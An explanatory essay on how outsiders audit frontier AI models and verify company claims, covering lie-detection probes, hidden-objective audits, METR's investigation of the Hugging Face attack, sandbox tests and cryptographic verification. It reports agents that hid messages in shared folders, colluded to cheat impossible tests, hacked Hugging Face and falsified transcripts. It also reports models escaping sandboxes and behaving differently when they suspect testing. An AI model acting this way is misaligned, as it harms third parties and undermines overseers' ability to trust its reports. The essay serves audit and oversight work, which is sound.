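The third audit used a probe to look for lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received an instruction, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one lie, Meta's Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish.

With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, probes scored 0.90 on average. Adding the internal layer closest to the output raised the score to 0.98, and probes with that layer scored 0.92 even with only 100 transcripts. Deeper layers and larger probes added little.

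These results show roughly how much less data an auditor needs with more access. For the Mistral model, a probe that used the text and a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words scored 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts. A probe that also used one internal layer scored 0.884 with only 180. Both combinations of data and access lie on the same *level curve*, a line joining all the combinations of resources that give equally good results. Between these two points on the curve, access to the layer reduced the data needed by a factor of about 17.

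The rate varied greatly between models. The table gives average scores for the largest probes.

| Audited model | 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 100 transcripts, one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Gemma, access to the layer helped as much as having about 30 times the data. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts couldn't make up for lacking that access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. But a regulator couldn't calculate in advance how much data would make up for limited access to an unreleased model, because the calculation requires full access to the model and a supply of responses already known to be lies.

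### From simulated audits to real ones

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation audits had only 865 parameters each, so all but the smallest probes were larger than the models they examined. An auditor of Claude or GPT would be examining a model far larger than any probe. The language models in the lie-detection audit were much more realistic in size, but they lied because they were told to.

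When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on. A real auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to look for, so the 0.98 in the main test greatly overstates how well the probes would do in a real audit.

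Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a test closer to a real investigation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could use the model only through its API, as ordinary customers do, did not.

This auditing game is good evidence that white-box access can matter when investigators don't know what they are looking for. But only one team lacked that access, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two a company would need to share. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of lie detectors in which white-box methods beat black-box ones only slightly.

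### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave one another messages by creating folders in a shared software store. They worked together on ways to cheat, and eventually hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

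OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. No law obliged it to do so. California's SB 53 did not even require a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits.
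- They could answer seven agreed questions, about matters such as which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions.
- Earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response were outside their remit.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

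The investigators also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the attack. It was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the model had done but couldn't run it again under different conditions. METR thought impossible tasks had led the agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents' recorded reasoning supports this, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it by giving the same model tasks it could solve.

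METR still found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seemed to be looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them more than for the answers. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they also worked out how to falsify the record of the commands they had run. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

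These findings depended on raw data. On the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. METR pointed out that these were incomplete, and on the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, including those of nearly every agent that had used the main message board. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor who receives only the examples a company has selected can't make this kind of check.

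OpenAI's control over publication kept some material out of METR's public report. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

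METR's incentives also matter. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. It didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it, so METR's findings are not an endorsement of the company's own account.

### When safeguards block the auditor

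Safeguards can obstruct an audit even when the auditor can use the model. METR first ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters while analysing the Hugging Face attack, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI switched the filters off for METR's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR called this change crucial to its work.

In mid-2026, several other researchers reported that Fable 5 refused requests about training language models, even small experimental ones. One stopped using it for such work, partly for fear that it might deliberately give poor answers without saying so. Another researcher doing similar work had no trouble, so it isn't clear how many audits the filters affected.

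Auditors' access also varied. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, while Apollo Research had only the filtered Fable. A METR researcher said that permanently having to use Fable with its AI-research filters would seriously impair the group's measurements of how well AI can do AI research. At the time, METR had not said publicly whether it could use Fable without those filters. Security firms could apply to formal programmes for access to less restricted models, but researchers who needed the AI-research filters lifted knew of no equivalent.

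Private contracts usually set the terms of outside auditors' access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the public can rarely see these terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. As a result, the public often can't tell whether an auditor found no problem or had no means of finding one.

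### Studying a model and working with one

Auditors need access to the model they are studying. They may also need a strong model as a tool to read records, write tests and check results. A company can grant one kind of access without the other. In the Hugging Face case, METR couldn't run the model mainly responsible but could use Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute.

An auditor studying a model may want to see its internal layers, retrain it, or write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues. But ordinary access can be enough for an auditor using a model as a tool, provided that the model is capable, has no filters that block the work, and can process large amounts of text.

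METR needed AI to review its roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were several million tokens long. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators had AI agents running on Sol do most of the reading, and checked samples of the agents' work.

### How well a weaker model can judge a stronger one

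METR's AI analysts made it possible to understand the incident in days, but they made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which METR asked to review the episode, suggested the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

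A stronger model might not have fixed this. Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. Sol's similarity to the agents in the attack may have been more of a problem than its limited capability, so a model from another company might have been more critical even if it was no more capable.

The lie-detection tests by Goyal and colleagues suggest that a far weaker judge can do well under the right conditions. Their probes had at most about 30,000 parameters in each block, while the models they judged had billions. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes. But the probes had access to the models' internals and were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie. They did badly on unfamiliar lies, as described above.

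An auditor using last year's public model to examine this year's private one falls between these cases. The public model is much more capable than a probe, but it may have access only to the private model's answers, and nobody has labelled the faults the auditor is looking for. METR's experience can't show how much a newer model would have helped, because METR didn't run the same analysis with models of different strengths and compare their errors. Doing so on transcripts with known faults would directly measure how much weaker tools reduce an audit's accuracy.

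### Why companies refuse access

Companies give three main reasons for limiting what auditors see: trade secrets, privacy and misuse. A model's internals can reveal how its developer built it, and its training data or usage records can contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access has let outsiders infer some of a model's characteristics, extract text it was trained on, distil it and get past its safeguards. White-box access could make all of this easier.

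Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, stress that publishing a model is irreversible. This is a weak objection to letting a few people inspect a model in the company's own offices. They also warn that refusing access can delay safety research until models are more dangerous.

Better methods of sharing could meet some of the companies' concerns. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that a company won't share directly, although METR's experience shows that such summaries can mislead. Tests by Goyal and colleagues suggest that if one internal layer gives most of the benefit for a particular audit, a company could reveal that layer and keep the rest of the model private.

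Companies may also develop safer ways to share models for internal use. As they hire more people, they have more reason to build systems that stop employees from copying or misusing models. They could then use the same systems for auditors at little extra cost. If there were far fewer auditors than employees, giving auditors access would add little to the existing risk.

### Proposals and their cost to independence

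*Embedded evaluators* would work inside an AI company, much as some bank supervisors work full-time in the banks they oversee. They could use internal models, read staff messages and follow problems as they arose, without taking sensitive material out of the building. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation.

Embedding evaluators inside an AI company could give them the deepest access, but probably only a few people at a time could do this. They would have to sign strict confidentiality agreements, which might stop them from working with other companies or telling the public what they saw. They would also depend every day on the cooperation of the people whose work they were judging. Goyal and colleagues contrast them with a larger group of outside auditors who have more independence but less access. If the public relied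 entirely on embedded evaluators, it would have little way to check them.

Some outside researchers want auditors to have access to the same models as a company's own staff. This would help most with reading large records and designing tests. But if access depends on the company's goodwill, the company can give it to people who are unlikely to challenge the company and withdraw it from those who do. A published access policy would at least make such changes visible. Auditors could also buy computing power and rent it to AI companies in return for access. That would give them something to bargain with, but also make them business partners of the companies they audit.

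In one variation, each company would give an auditor such as METR access to its best models for examining its competitors. The auditor would then not have to use a model to investigate itself or a closely related model. The auditor would still depend on the companies as a group, and they might all prefer a lenient one.

A legal duty to undergo audits could make auditors' access less dependent on companies' goodwill, because it would make it harder for a company to refuse an audit altogether. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, proposes audit requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI. Such requirements could also lead auditors to compete to please the companies that hire them, as has happened with financial auditors.

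To protect against that, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one does for the accountants who audit American listed companies. The proposal also lets auditors change the scope of their work when they find something new, which METR's seven agreed questions did not allow.

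The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible, so even a strict audit law passed now couldn't give the public complete assurance. Many of the paper's contributors work for auditing or evaluation groups that would gain business from such a law, though their low rating of existing audits reflects poorly on those groups.

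Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice promise evaluators adequate access, but they may consider security risks when deciding what is adequate. Evaluators therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, although the EU's AI Office has the power to demand access for itself.

The code's wording also mainly concerns access to the model under evaluation. Some outside researchers argue for a broader reading because they think an evaluator with little time needs a strong model as a tool to do an adequate job. Neither reading would necessarily have helped in the Hugging Face case, because the EU's rules may not cover an internal prototype like the one that led the attack.

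## Checking claims about models the public cannot use

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, because a written proof should contain everything a reader needs to judge it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, all from a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An expert could find such an error by hand.

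But few people have time to read 722 research papers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Ordinary computers can help, because about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code they can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

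### How a proof checker works

Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Checking a proof takes four steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem as a precise statement in Lean.
2. The same author, or another, writes the proof as code, which can use theorems already in Lean's library.
3. Lean expands the code into a complete chain of elementary steps.
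4. A small program called the *kernel* tests whether every step follows from fixed logical rules. If one doesn't, it rejects the proof.

For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even can be stated formally as follows. If *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for whole numbers *a* and *b*, then *m* + *n* = 2*c* for some whole number *c*. The proof sets *c* = *a* + *b* and uses the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). If a sign error changed this to *c* = *a* − *b*, the proof would be rejected.

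*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The honesty and skill of a proof's author therefore don't matter. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in a talk also called *Lean* that people who doubt the kernel can export a proof and check it independently.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Suppose a paper claims that all prime numbers have some property, but its formal statement covers only the primes between 24 and 28. There are none, so the statement is true but empty, and the kernel accepts a proof of it. Real mismatches can be harder to spot. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning.

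Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The technology firm noze drew the same conclusion about earlier OpenAI results in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The nearly 400 other manuscripts could not be checked this way, and OpenAI itself warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

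### From a result to a capability

Readers can learn more from the manuscripts about mathematics than about the model. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Outsiders can check the successes, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the number of attempts and the amount of human help. OpenAI also estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Readers can't confirm that either, because a proof doesn't necessarily show how much computing it took to find.

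Releasing the model removes some of this doubt. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, each with Lean code. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices for Sol. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so customers could test it on hard problems themselves. They needed new problems because the ten solutions were already public, and the released version may have differed from the internal one.

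### A discovery without details

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

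Mathematicians outside the companies have nothing to check. The best outside support comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms. He also said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency's confirmation may therefore not be fully independent.

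Official accounts of the danger differ in tone. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the NSA, jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Both could be right if an attack is possible but still very expensive. That would fit the report in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

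Both companies brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because the change is expensive, it is some evidence that they believe the finding, but readers must still trust them on the mathematics, as with DES in the 1970s.

Anthropic had published a different cryptographic finding a few days earlier, on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. By 4 December the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had publicly written that the attack would need an enormous quantum computer and did not improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers against the mainstream methods (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Other cryptographers can check her assessment by reading the same work.

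### The NSA's request

Even fewer people may be able to check such findings in future. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October. The joint statement mentioned no pause, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, so outsiders can't confirm that the research has stopped.

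The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it would become classified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when". The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the unnamed sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

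Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose when defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries may make the same discoveries and because people can trust a cipher only after many independent experts have failed to break it. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her position leaves open how long details can stay secret before secrecy prevents the scrutiny she values. Anthropic has deadlines for disclosing software flaws, but the joint statement gave none for these weaknesses.

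### Commitments

Cryptography offers partial substitutes for trust. One is a *commitment*, which lets a company fix the text of its discovery now and reveal it later. The company writes down the discovery, adds a long random number, and publishes only a hash, a short string computed from the two together. When it later reveals the text and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the text and using the hash to confirm their guess.

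With the common hash function SHA-256, finding two texts with the same fingerprint should take about 2^128 attempts, so the company can't practically swap one text for another. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published commitments when they made their discoveries, they could later prove they had the findings by then.

A commitment doesn't show that the committed text is correct. A company could also commit to several contradictory texts and later open only the one that turned out to be right, so readers would need to know how many commitments it had made. Nobody can force the company to open any of them, either.

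### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls looked identical to her, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. He is convinced without learning which ball is red.

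Google used a modern version of this idea in March 2026. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced a method that would let a future quantum computer break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. The method would need about a twentieth as many physical *qubits*, the basic units of such a machine, as earlier estimates suggested. Google did not publish its circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations, because attackers might one day use them.

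Google ran a public program on each secret circuit. The program counted the circuit's operations and tested it on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. Google then published a short proof that a circuit of the stated size had passed, as Symbolic Software (2026) explains. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gives wrong answers on a fraction *p* of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests is

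(1 − *p*)^9,024.

If an honest mistake made the circuit fail on one input in 1,000, the tests would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing it. For a mistake affecting one input in 10,000, the chance would have been 41%. Missing the rarer error matters little here, because the quantum attack still works if the circuit occasionally fails.

The proof covers only the one step of the attack that the program tested, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the whole attack in minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware. The checking program can also have faults. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm used bugs in Google's program to make a false proof that passed. Its circuit appeared to use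 none of the most demanding operations but actually used nearly six million. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

Google's circuits stayed secret for two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out similarly efficient ones by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvements, congratulated him and concluded that researchers should publish openly (Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). Announcing a hidden solution tells criminals whom to threaten for it. Gidney argues that it also attracts more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find.

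If Gidney is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could let others check their claim only by giving defenders less time. They would also normally have to name the algorithm their attack weakens. Google's type of proof relies on elliptic curves, so if the undisclosed weaknesses affect those, such proofs may be less trustworthy than they seem.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Neither technique lets the public verify every company claim. The table sorts claims by what outsiders can check without using the model.

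| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A finished result, such as a proof | The result itself | How the model found it, and how often it failed |
| A capability, such as code-breaking | Answers to new problems that outsiders choose | The cost, and any human help |
| The absence of a capability | Whether the published tests seem thorough | Whether better methods would bring the capability out |
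| Safety in internal use | Incidents whose effects reach other people | Everything that stays inside the company |
| Lack of misuse | Evidence from victims, if they notice | The completeness of the holder's records |

A company can demonstrate a capability without giving anyone the model. To prove that it could break a cipher, for example, it could ask cryptographers for a newly made key and return the secret. They could confirm the answer in seconds without learning the method. But this works only if the attack is practical, and VandeHei's report suggests that the December attacks are not.

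Proving that a model lacks a capability is much harder than proving that it has one, which takes a single success. However many times the model fails, it might succeed on another attempt. Similarly, if a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble it.

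When a model is publicly available, thousands of users look for counterexamples to claims about it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A restricted model has fewer users, and they have a reason not to embarrass the company that approved their access.

### A "low" risk rating

In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, a rating that depends on the kinds of claims that are harder to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one of the tests behind the rating. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

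That looks like a large improvement, but part of it may be due to the model recognising the tests. Anthropic found that the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, which had a version before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Institute's test is a valuable outside check, but it gives the public more reason to doubt that a low failure rate in tests predicts behaviour in real use.

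Outsiders would need records of the model's ordinary work at Anthropic to judge the rating properly, because there it may have access to valuable systems and no indication that it is being tested. Only Anthropic has those records. Although the attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, METR still needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn how many agents had taken part. If an agent misbehaved entirely within its developer's network, outsiders might never know to investigate.

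Government reviewers can examine some models that the public can't use. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These reviews may well catch dangerous models, but the public can't use them to check a company's rating because the results are secret.

Knowing exactly how a model behaves would not show how people use it. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from the waves it sends through the ground, but an agency that used a model to decipher intercepted messages might leave no trace for the senders to find. A company could publish a daily cryptographic commitment to its usage log, so that an inspector could later detect any changes to the log. The inspector still couldn't tell whether the log included every use, and it would not include uses of a stolen copy running on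 someone else's computers.
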